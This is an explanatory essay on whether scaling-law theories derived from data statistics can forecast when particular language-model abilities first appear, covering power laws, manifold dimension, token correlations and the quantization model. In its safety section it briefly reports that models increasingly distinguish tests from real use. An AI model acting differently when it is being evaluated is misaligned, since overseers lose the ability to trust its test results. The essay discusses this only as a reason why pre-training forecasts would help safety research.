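# Can theories that derive scaling laws from data predict when particular AI behaviors appear?

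## What is a scaling law, and what would it mean to predict a behavior from one?

A scaling law is a regular relation between a machine-learning model's average error and the resources used to train it. The best-known scaling laws concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before paying for a large training run, developers use these laws to estimate how well the resulting model will predict text. Estimating when a model will first show a particular behavior is much harder.

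A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. These set how strongly each unit in the network affects the next. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next.

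The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was 1/2, 4.6 nats if it was 1/100, and zero if it was 1. Scaling laws describe the average loss over a large body of text that the model has not seen.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous, varied collection of text. In post-training, developers refine the network by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. The classic scaling laws and the theories that try to explain them are about pretraining. This is a limitation because, according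 to the same report, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

### The power law of 2020

The standard starting point is the work of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained networks with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. As long as neither data nor training time was holding the network back, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N like this:

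L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13. The exponent, 0.076, sets how fast the loss falls as parameters are added. Multiplying the parameters by ten divides the loss by 10^0.076, a cut of about 16 percent. Going from 100 million parameters to a billion takes the loss from about 2.83 nats to 2.38, and the probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from a geometric average of about 6 percent to 9 percent. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times the parameters. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relation is a straight line that slopes gently downward. Kaplan and colleagues found similar lines for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, with an exponent of 0.050.

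These exponents have since been superseded. In 2020 Kaplan's group advised putting most of any increase in compute into parameters, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount how later researchers traced the disagreement to choices of method, such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune the training settings. Those choices distort results for small models most. In their own experiments, Lourie, Cho and colleagues could not see the law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

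The usual formula today also includes a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants to estimate. E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponents α and β apply only to the loss above E, so they are not directly comparable with 0.076. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep-learning theory, warns that slopes differ between experimental regimes and treats the law as "a local empirical model rather than as a universal theorem."

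### Smooth averages, sudden abilities

In March 2023 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 by having it summarize a long blog post in one sentence and then rewrite the sentence so that every word began with the same letter. Capelouto (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things* that it succeeded with A, G and even Q. The previous model, GPT-3.5, could not do it. A reader could not have predicted this new ability from a table of losses.

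Average loss can fall smoothly even when a model acquires a particular skill suddenly. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 1. The average loss then drops by 0.00004 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that loss varies by roughly 0.02 nats between runs that differ only in their random starting point. That is 500 times larger than the drop, so the skill could appear suddenly without visibly changing the loss curve. Researchers still dispute how many of the reported jumps in ability are real and how many come from all-or-nothing scoring.

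Even apart from sudden jumps, many abilities do not improve smoothly with scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, changed direction, got worse with scale or improved suddenly. Irregular scaling is therefore hard to dismiss as a rare exception, but the 39 percent figure comes from one set of models and may differ in other settings. The researchers also found that the same task can scale regularly in one experimental setup and irregularly in another.

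Loss still carries a lot of information about abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss, trained on the same data, have the same capabilities, even across different architectures. But someone has to have tested a model at a given loss to know what those capabilities are.

Even this correspondence is probably weaker for single abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on a finding by Zhao and colleagues that, on many tasks, some models of a given size solve the task reliably while others fail entirely. These models differ only in their random starting point, and larger models are more likely to succeed. The 2026 experiments, on models of 14 to 410 million parameters with ten random starts each, found that chance also affects when an ability appears during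 training. If this also holds for larger models, even a perfect theory could predict only the probability that an ability appears at a given point in training.

### Fitting a curve and deriving one

Researchers can get a scaling law in two ways. They can choose a formula and estimate its constants from the results of past training runs, but this curve fit doesn't explain why the constants have those values. They can also derive the curve from something else, in this case the structure of the training data.

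OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows how well curve fitting can work. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the curve to forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without looking at any partial results, and the forecast was very close. OpenAI then forecast an ability, writing short Python programs, using a test called HumanEval. It predicted the pass rate, the share of attempts that produce a correct program, averaged over problems on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The published example, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. The other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest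 problems.

This is impressive, but OpenAI fit the curve only to problems that every small model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It had to, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. A model that fails a thousand times in a row could have a true pass rate of one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion, and those rates would lead to very different predictions. A curve can't be fit to a behavior that hasn't appeared yet, because there are no earlier points to fit it to.

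A finer measure sometimes helps, because the probability that a model gives to the right answer may rise gradually long before that answer becomes the most likely one, which supplies some points to fit. The fit then depends on the assumption that one formula covers the whole range. Lourie, Hu and Cho point out that this assumption fails for emergent abilities because the curve has a structural break, and the function that describes one side does not apply to the other.

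A derivation could in principle get around this, because it starts from facts about the data and doesn't need a model that already shows the behavior. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, for instance, networks learn discrete skills in order of how often the training text requires them, and researchers can count how often things occur in a text before training starts. In practice a derivation will usually need some fitting too, at least to find how many examples a network needs, but researchers can estimate a constant like that from skills that small models already have.

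However, these theories mostly derive the exponent, which is the slope of the average. Many different sets of skills, learned in different orders, would produce the same slope. So a theory can get the exponent exactly right without predicting when a model will learn to alliterate.

### What an onset prediction has to contain

It is easy to judge a prediction too generously once the outcome is known. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) usefully suggests stating which features the prediction uses and which measurable outcome it predicts. In one of its examples, a company forecasts a new model's task performance from its compute, tokens and parameters. A prediction of an onset, the amount of training, data or parameters at which a behavior first appears, must specify four things.

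1. A named behavior. "New abilities will emerge" does not count, however true it turns out to be.
2. A measure, with the pass mark fixed in advance. Someone who scores the share of words beginning with Q will date the onset of alliteration earlier than someone who wants the whole sentence right.
3. A scale, with an error range: so many parameters, tokens or operations, give or take.
4. Inputs available before training. Statistics of the training text qualify, and so do results from smaller models. Checkpoints from the run in question do not, and neither does a constant that somebody adjusted once the onset was known.

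To use invented numbers, a prediction that met all four might be that a model of this design will write correct one-letter summaries for at least half of 200 unseen articles once its training compute reaches 10^24 operations, within a factor of three. The prediction would be based on counts of similar wordplay in the training text. Kaplan and colleagues' law does not meet this standard because it does not specify a behavior. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast specified a behavior and a measure of it, and used only prior information, but the small models could already do the task. The forecast was useful for predicting improvement, but it did not predict when a behavior would first appear.

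When the exponent is small, a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the predicted scale. Suppose a theory correctly identifies the loss at which an ability appears, but the forecast of the loss is off by 5 percent. With an exponent of 0.076, the predicted number of parameters would be off by a factor of about two. With the compute exponent of 0.050, the predicted compute would be off by a factor closer to three. Random initialization adds further uncertainty.

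### Competence and disposition

"The model does X" can mean that the model can do X when the task calls for it (competence) or that it tends to do X when nobody asks for it (disposition). Evaluation researchers usually call these capability and propensity. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that the European Union's code of practice for AI is among the sources that suggest considering propensities.

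More competence generally means more success, whereas a disposition can be too weak or too strong. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1 percent chance of $500. The even chance of $30 pays best on average, at $15. A reckless model takes the long shot and a timid one takes the $10, though both can do the arithmetic. The researchers used prompts to push models from six families toward or away from tendencies such as risk aversion, and then predicted the models' behavior on new tasks. Competence and disposition together predicted that behavior better than either did alone.

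That experiment matters for forecasting from data because a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the same pretrained network can behave cautiously or recklessly depending on the prompt. We might be able to predict from a count of patterns in the training text when a model becomes able to mislead someone, but that would not be a prediction of whether it will do so unprompted.

### Why safety researchers want such predictions

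Predicting a dangerous ability before training would give developers time to prepare, and the prediction would not depend on how the finished model behaves in tests. The International AI Safety Report finds that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict real-world risk, and that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, make the broader case in a position paper. They compare AI development to industrial chemistry: engineers control the ingredients and conditions and hit a target loss, as the scaling laws predict, but unlike chemists they do not know the exact properties of the product in advance. Part of the trouble is that networks can reach equally low loss by different internal routes, and then behave differently on inputs unlike their training data. So they want a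 theory that runs from patterns in the data, through the structures that form inside the network, to behavior. (This sits awkwardly with the finding that equal loss means equal capabilities. One way to reconcile them is that benchmarks mostly test familiar territory, and the worry is about the unfamiliar kind.)

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw a parallel with the steam engine. Tinkerers built the early engines without much theory, which was fine until engines ran at higher pressures and temperatures and people died. Safety then required thermodynamics. The parallel is a fair argument that a comparable theory for AI would be valuable, but it does not show that one is within reach, and they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be intractable. They also flag a problem specific to reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions help produce the data it learns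 from. Part of the training data therefore does not exist until training is under way and cannot be counted beforehand.

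## How can the geometry and statistics of data set the slope of a loss curve?

Real data vary in far fewer ways than they could. A photograph with a million pixels contains a million numbers, but if a photographer puts a vase on a turntable and takes a picture at every angle, only the angle changes between pictures. The pictures lie along a curve in a million-dimensional space. Mathematicians use the word "manifold" for the curve or surface that data lie on, and the number of independent directions in which the data vary is their intrinsic dimension, d. The geometric theories of scaling laws derive the exponent from d.

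### Cutting a surface into pieces

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats learning as approximating a function on such a surface. The function might be the probability that the next token is "the", which varies with the preceding text.

In one dimension, the function is a smooth, wavy line, and the network approximates it with short straight segments. A segment can match the line's height and slope but not its bend, so the gap between them grows with the square of the segment's length. If the segments are half as long, the gap falls to a quarter. The loss is proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to a sixteenth. In general, pieces with sides of length s leave a loss proportional to s^4.

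The dimension determines how many pieces this takes. Halving the sides takes twice as many pieces on a line, four times as many on a flat surface and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. So N pieces have sides proportional to N^(-1/d), and the loss is

L(N) ∝ (N^(-1/d))^4 = N^(-4/d)

The exponent is therefore 4/d. The argument so far is textbook mathematics. Sharma and Kaplan conjecture that a network with N parameters behaves like an approximation with about N adjustable pieces. This is plausible for networks built from ReLUs, units whose output stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, because such networks compute functions made of flat pieces. In language modeling, the same exponent applies to the part of the loss above the floor.

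If d is 8, the exponent is 0.5, and four times the parameters halve the loss. If d is 40, the exponent is 0.1, and halving the loss takes 1,024 times the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 would correspond to a d of about 53. With that many dimensions, multiplying the parameters by 100,000 shortens the sides of the pieces by about a fifth. This small change in resolution helps explain why the power law holds over such a huge range of parameter counts.

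### Does the dimension match the slope?

The theory would be circular without a separate way to measure d. Sharma and Kaplan treat each input's activations in a trained network's last hidden layer as the coordinates of a point, then estimate d by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. The second neighbor is typically 1.41 times as far away as the first in two dimensions, but only 1.014 times as far in 50. The method is fairly accurate up to a d of about 20 and usually underestimates d above that.

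Their cleanest test used a "teacher" network with random weights and between 2 and 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate it, with an unlimited supply of examples, and found that 4/α was almost equal to the measured dimension. When they changed how they penalized errors, the exponent shifted as the theory predicts. Then they added together a three-input teacher and a six-input teacher that shared no inputs. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two teachers' dimensions, but the exponent matched that of the six-input teacher alone, because a student can learn each part separately. So 4/d is a lower bound on the exponent, which can be larger when the data has this kind of structure.

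On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled photographs, the exponents of simple image classifiers matched 4/d quite well, although even the smallest networks overfitted. The trends on three other image sets were less clear.

In the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension above 90, not the 53 that equality would require. This satisfies the bound, but any dimension above 53 would too, so the test is weak. The first attention layer gave values between 50 and 80, but they decided they could not justify using it. When they took all their points from a single passage of 1,024 tokens, the dimension was about 7, so text may not have a single intrinsic dimension.

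### When the slope depends on the data

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) describes two regimes, one of which is resolution-limited. In that regime, one resource is practically unlimited, and the scarce one determines how finely the network can divide the surface on which the data lie. Adding data then has much the same effect as adding parameters, because the distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks in proportion to D^(-1/d), where D is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the surface.

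In the variance-limited regime, researchers increase a resource that is already plentiful, for example by giving a small network more and more data. The network has no capacity left to draw finer distinctions, so extra data only reduce the noise from the random choice of training examples. That noise contributes a loss proportional to 1/D. The exponent is 1 whatever the data look like, and Bahri and colleagues measured values very close to 1 across many networks and datasets. The slope therefore depends on the data only in the resolution-limited regime, which is also closer to how developers train real networks.

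The same group also linked dimension to the older theory of kernel methods. A kernel is a formula for how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts the answer for a new input by combining the answers for similar training inputs. Very wide neural networks can behave like kernel methods. A kernel splits into independent patterns over the surface, much as a sound splits into pure tones. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much it contributes. The kernel's spectrum is the list of these eigenvalues from largest to smallest, usually with broad patterns first and finer ones later. In many cases the spectrum follows a power law, with the i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^-(1+α).

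D examples are roughly enough to learn the first D patterns. The remaining loss is the sum of all the later eigenvalues, which is proportional to D^(-α). A surface of higher dimension has room for many more patterns at each level of fineness, so the eigenvalues can fall more slowly. For a typical kernel that can be differentiated t times, α is t/d, again a constant divided by the dimension. The exponent is the same for parameters and data in this setting.

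On ordinary image sets, Bahri and colleagues found the relation between exponent and dimension "less clear" than with teacher and student networks. In another experiment, which bears directly on behaviors, they changed the task by merging the 100 classes of an image dataset into broader categories, and the exponent did not visibly change. Adding noise to the images changed it a lot. The slope apparently depended on the images and hardly at all on the task.

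### Transformers and the trouble with measuring text

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved error bounds for transformers, the networks behind most language models. They assume less smoothness than Sharma and Kaplan, since the function may have sharp corners as long as its steepness is limited. The approximation error then falls only as N^(-2/d), where N is the number of parameters. Estimating these parameters from n training examples adds an error of about N/n. Choosing N to balance the two errors gives an exponent of 2/(d + 2) for data, compared with 2/d for parameters.

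They estimated d from the vectors that represent individual tokens in the final layer of a 125-million-parameter model. They did this for web text, database code and TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For web text, d was about 15.6, which gives a data exponent of 0.114. All three predictions were within 0.02 of the measured exponents. Guessing 0.125 for every dataset would have done nearly as well, with an error of at most 0.025, because the measured exponents all lay between 0.10 and 0.15. The theory did correctly predict that TinyStories would have the steepest slope.

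The predictions for model size were worse. A dimension of 15.6 implies a parameter exponent of about 0.13, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076. Havrilla and Liao's two formulas can also be checked without knowing the dimension, because together they determine the data exponent from the parameter exponent. They predict a data exponent of 0.070 for GPT-2, compared with a measured 0.095, and 0.25 for Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla models, compared with a measured 0.28.

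It is hard to reconcile a dimension near 16 with Sharma and Kaplan's figure of more than 90. The two groups sampled tokens differently and used different estimators. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 15 to 22 for models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which favors the lower figure. Working backward from published slopes doesn't settle the matter either:

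| Formula | d implied by Kaplan and colleagues' exponent (0.076) | d implied by Chinchilla's exponent (0.34) |
|---|---|---|
| d = 2/α | 26 | 6 |
| d = 4/α | 53 | 12 |

*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which uses 2/α, treats such values as order-of-magnitude estimates and attributes Kaplan and colleagues' low exponent partly to under-training of the larger models. In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) show that a curve with a true exponent of 1/3 looks much flatter if one ignores the loss floor. On such a curve, a floor of only 1 percent of the starting loss makes up half the remaining loss at N = 10^6. Sharma and Kaplan's derivation concerns the loss above the floor, so 0.34 is arguably the value it should have to match, and their bound then holds by an even wider margin.

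According to Succi and colleagues, roughness also lowers the exponent, to 4h/d, where h is 1 for a smooth function and 1/3 for the velocity of a turbulent fluid. Nobody knows the right h for text. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), which studies networks that send each token through only a few of their parts, infers smoothness from the slopes and gets somewhat different values from model size and from data. Because d, the numerator and the smoothness can all vary this much, geometry can fit almost any slope that a language model produces.

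### Two statistics of language

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two statistics of the text instead of the dimension.

One relevant property of the data is how quickly the connection between two tokens fades with distance. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, a table records the difference between how often the two occur n positions apart and how often they would do so by chance. The table's largest singular value, which measures the strength of its strongest pattern, shrinks as n^(-β).

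The other is how quickly the benefit of extra context shrinks. For an ideal predictor that uses only the previous n tokens, the average uncertainty about the next token falls toward a floor as n grows, and the gap above the floor shrinks as n^(-γ).

The derivation starts with sampling noise. In a training set of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations with a strength of about 1/√P. A network can only learn to use tokens n positions back if the real correlation stands out above this noise, so n^(-β) has to exceed c/√P, where c is a constant. This requires a training set of at least

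P*(n) ∝ n^(2β)

tokens. Conversely, a training set of P tokens lets the network look back about P^(1/(2β)) positions. Cagnetta and colleagues then assume that the network quickly learns to make good use of everything within this horizon. The remaining loss comes mainly from what lies beyond it, and inserting the horizon into n^(-γ) gives a loss above the floor proportional to P^(-γ/(2β)). The data exponent is γ/(2β).

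They trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on TinyStories, and GPT-2-style models on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The measured ranges below are 95 percent intervals, listed with the smallest training sets first.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
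| Measured, first 5 dataset sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all fitted sizes | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 sizes) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 sizes) |

This is a good match, and much more specific than any result from the geometric theories for text. On TinyStories, the match gets worse as the fit includes larger training sets, and the last interval only just overlaps the prediction. This may be because the horizon is approaching the model's context length, where Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail. Havrilla and Liao measured an exponent below 0.15 on the same stories, so the measured slope evidently depends on the experimental setup.

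Cagnetta and colleagues ran a more demanding test that treats each distance separately. For many values of n, they plotted the loss of a model that sees exactly n previous tokens against the size of its training set. The curves were far apart at first, but they fell onto a single curve when the researchers rescaled the data axis by n^(2β) and the loss axis by n^γ. For LLaMA-style models on TinyStories, the curves lined up best with a β of about 0.65, which is well outside the measured range, and the researchers do not explain the discrepancy.

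The formula has no free parameters, in the sense that nothing was adjusted to make the slopes agree. But γ could not be found by counting, because there are far too many possible contexts, so it was estimated from the losses of trained models, including the one with the most data. Other types of model, including one based purely on counting, gave consistent values, so γ is probably a property of the text. For WikiText, the central estimate rests on only three points. The experiments also cover horizons of only a few tens of tokens, while current models can take in more than 100,000. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports scaling laws from artificial data whose correlations do not follow a power law, so power laws in the data may not be necessary.

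### Where individual behaviors drop out

Each derivation loses sight of individual behaviors at a different step.

Sharma and Kaplan lose them when they add up the error over the whole surface. Before that step there is a separate error at every point, and a behavior presumably depends on the errors in some region. Afterward only N, d and a constant are left. Keeping the regions separate would not produce an onset by itself, because the error in every region shrinks gradually. Somebody would still have to choose a pass mark. (Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, combines surfaces with discrete subtasks in one model.)

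The kernel version gives the order in which patterns are learned, until its last step adds up all the patterns not yet learned. But these patterns are wave-like mathematical functions over the data, and no one knows how to translate them into behaviors such as alliterating. Havrilla and Liao's proof leaves out behaviors from the start, because its bound covers every function with a given smoothness and so cannot depend on which function the network is learning.

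Cagnetta and colleagues reduce a table of correlations between all pairs of tokens to its single strongest pattern, and they average uncertainty over every context of the same length. Both steps discard information and leave only the effect of distance, but for distance the theory comes close to predicting an onset. On TinyStories, doubling the distance at which a model can use earlier tokens should take about 3.4 times as much data. Reaching ten times as far should take about 58 times as much, or between 44 and 76 times given the uncertainty in β. So someone who has seen when a model begins to benefit from tokens 3 positions back can forecast when it will begin to benefit from tokens 30 back.

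The theory can predict when a model will start using longer context only after one such point has been observed, because the prediction depends on a constant, c, that Cagnetta and colleagues leave unspecified. It also gives the same date for everything a model might do with a token 30 positions back, whether that is closing a quotation or remembering who is speaking. According to their appendix, each weaker correlation becomes detectable when its strength exceeds the noise, so a correlation one-tenth as strong needs 100 times as much data. This threshold could in principle be used to predict when each narrower skill appears, but somebody would first have to work out which correlations each skill depends on.

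## How does the theory of discrete skills turn frequency into a forecast?

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) derive the slope of the scaling law from individual behaviors, whereas the theories of geometry and text statistics average over them. They suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers. They call these quanta, after Max Planck's quanta of energy, and make three hypotheses about them.

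1. A network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends only on which quanta it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. A bigger network, or one with more data, simply gets further down the list.
3. The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. A quantum's use frequency is the share of training tokens on which it improves prediction.

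In symbols, the k-th most used quantum has a use frequency of

p_k ∝ k^-(a+1)

where a is a positive constant. If a is 0.35, the network needs the second quantum 39 percent as often as the first, and the thousandth about one 11,000th as often. The frequencies of words in a text follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law, so the third hypothesis is a natural guess, though nobody can list the quanta and check.

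### From frequencies to exponents

The derivation takes two simplifying assumptions. Each token depends on at most one quantum, which Michaud and colleagues call monogenic, borrowing the word for traits like cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene. (A polygenic token depends on several quanta.) And every quantum lowers the loss on its own tokens by the same amount, Δ. Once a network has learned the first n quanta, the loss above the floor E comes entirely from the ones it hasn't learned:

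L − E = Δ × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ∝ n^(-a)

The last step replaces the sum with an integral, the area under k^-(a+1) from n to infinity, which equals n^(-a)/a. If a is 0.35, learning ten times as many quanta reduces the loss above the floor to 45 percent of its previous value. The result doesn't depend much on the second assumption. When Michaud and colleagues let rarer quanta reduce the loss more than common ones, they still got a power law or something very close to it.

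To turn n into parameters, they assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for N/C quanta, and

L − E ∝ N^(-a)

The parameter exponent is therefore a. For data, they assume a learning threshold τ, the number of relevant examples that a network needs before it learns a quantum. A training set of D tokens contains about D × p_k tokens that use quantum k, so the last quantum to make it is the one for which D × p_n = τ. Solving for n gives

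n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(a+1)), and so L − E ∝ D^(-a/(a+1))

The data exponent, a/(a+1), is always smaller than the parameter exponent. A model with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many quanta, but each new quantum is rarer than the last, so a model trained on ten times the data learns only about 5.5 times as many (again with an a of 0.35). Michaud and colleagues also get the exponent a/(a+1) for a single pass through the data if the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k.

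*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) had already derived the data exponent from an even simpler model, in which one example is enough to learn a feature. The learner is a lookup table. Each input has a single feature, and the table stores the answer the first time that feature appears, so the learner makes mistakes only on features it hasn't seen before. If feature i has frequency θ_i, the chance of a mistake after n examples is the sum of θ_i(1 − θ_i)^n over all features. Most of this sum comes from features with frequency around 1/n, which are just rare enough for the table to have missed. If the frequencies are proportional to i^-(a+1), the error is proportional to n^(-a/(a+1)).

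Hutter also showed that if there are finitely many features, all equally common, the error falls exponentially. If the frequencies fall exponentially, the error falls as 1/n, which is much steeper than anything measured in language models. So the shallow slopes that researchers see come from the long tail of rare features, not from discreteness alone.

Michaud and colleagues added parameters, the threshold and tests on neural networks. The threshold makes learning depend less on luck. After 1/p examples, a lookup table has only a 63 percent chance of containing a feature with frequency p. With a threshold of 1,000 relevant examples, the number in a random sample typically varies by only about 3 percent, so the onset should be quite sharp.

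### An artificial task with known frequencies

Michaud and colleagues invented an artificial task, called multitask sparse parity, in which researchers can set the frequencies themselves. Each input is a string of 600 zeros and ones. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is a one, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must do. In each subtask, the network must determine whether three particular bits among the last 100 contain an odd or an even number of ones. A network that uses only two of the right three bits does no better than chance, so the task offers little room for partial success.

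The researchers set a to 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and appeared 6,000 times as often as the rarest. They trained networks with one hidden layer. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order from the most common subtask to the rarest, so the average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly, approximately as a power law. The same thing happened when they varied the number of training examples or the width of the network. Width gave the noisiest results, possibly because a network's random starting point influences which subtasks it learns.

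The exponents did not match so well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured 0.45. They traced the gap to the rare subtasks, which the network learned faster than expected. The time needed to learn a subtask of frequency p grew as p^-0.81, when the theory requires p^-1. A subtask 1,000 times rarer than another therefore took about 270 times as long to learn. A forecast that multiplied the common subtask's learning time by 1,000 would have been nearly four times too long.

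The data exponent was also well above a/(a+1) when a was small. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to scoring each network when its average loss was lowest, since networks learned some subtasks later. When they counted every subtask that a network eventually learned, the number grew roughly as D^(1/(a+1)), as predicted. So in this experiment the theory predicted the number of subtasks a network would learn better than it predicted average loss, and the number of subtasks is more useful for forecasting onsets.

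Why should a skill appear suddenly at all? Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, give an answer for the same task. In their model, the strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, roughly one for each layer of a network. The larger one number is, the faster training increases the other, so growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. As a fraction of full strength, skill k after training time T is

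R_k(T) = 1 / (1 + c × e^(-r × p_k × T))

where c depends on the initial strength and r on the settings of the training. Frequency appears only in the product p_k × T, so a skill used half as often follows the same S-shaped curve at half the speed. Nam and colleagues derive the same exponents as Michaud and colleagues, with proofs and error bounds. They also derive an exponent of a/(a+2) for compute, when a developer divides it optimally between parameters and training time.

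In this model the skills are built in, but a real network has to learn which bits matter. Nam and colleagues therefore trained a network on one skill alone and found that it needed about 800 examples. They used this threshold to predict when a network would learn each of five skills, with an a of 0.6. Dividing 800 by each skill's frequency gives about 1,350 training examples for the first skill and about 17,700 for the fifth. The predicted curves were close to the observed ones. Nam and colleagues made the same kind of prediction for parameters (about four hidden units per skill) and for training time, each with one constant fitted to the single-skill network. The time each skill took to emerge also grew as k^(a+1) in a transformer.

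The networks took longer than predicted to perfect a skill, and when they had seen only a few relevant examples, they learned less than predicted. In the tests of network width, some networks used their few hidden units to learn a rare skill before a common one, which made the results more variable.

Apart from the lack of an error range, this is a real onset prediction. It specifies a skill, a measure of that skill, and the number of examples at which it should appear, using inputs from outside the run being predicted. But the researchers had two advantages that nobody has with text. They had chosen the frequencies themselves, and all five skills were equally hard.

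### Working a forecast

The same rule would give a forecast for a language model:

data needed = learning threshold / use frequency

If a skill improves prediction on one training token in a billion, and a model needs 1,000 such tokens to learn it, the model should acquire the skill after about a trillion training tokens. This calculation doesn't use the exponent a, so a theorist could be wrong about the slope of the loss curve and still forecast the skill correctly.

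Errors in the two inputs pass straight through to the answer. This is what happens if each could be wrong by a factor of ten:

| | Threshold of 100 | Threshold of 1,000 | Threshold of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used once in 100 million tokens | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| Used once in 1 billion tokens | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Used once in 10 billion tokens | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 100 trillion |

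An error in one input changes the forecast by a factor of ten. Two errors can cancel out, but if they compound, the forecast ranges from 10 billion to 100 trillion tokens, which would cover almost every language model that anyone might train. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models, which researchers often use for experiments, on about 300 billion tokens, and DCLM-Pool, a public collection of web text, contains 240 trillion.

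The threshold is probably the easier input to improve. If two skills have the same threshold, it cancels out, so a skill used one-thirtieth as often should take 30 times as much data. Someone who has watched a small model learn the common skill can then forecast the rare one, much as Nam and colleagues did. But this only works if both skills take the same number of examples to learn, and adding two numbers presumably takes a different number from remembering a capital city.

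Use frequency is hard to measure. Alliteration, the skill behind GPT-4's one-letter summaries, is an example. Counting the word "alliteration" in the training text would be easy, but most passages that contain the word discuss alliteration without using it. Counting runs of words that begin with the same letter would include many accidental ones. The theory depends on the number of tokens that a model would predict better if it could alliterate, and it isn't obvious how to find that number without a model that can. Michaud and colleagues discuss forecasting in only one sentence, where they say it should be possible if one could estimate how often a skill would benefit prediction in the training text.

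A forecast in parameters also requires the skill's rank, which is the number of other quanta the network will learn first. A skill used once per billion tokens ranks at about 1.8 million if a is 0.35, and at about 20 million if a is 0.083, the value Michaud and colleagues infer from the Pythia models. The rank must then be multiplied by the number of parameters per quantum, which nobody has measured for language.

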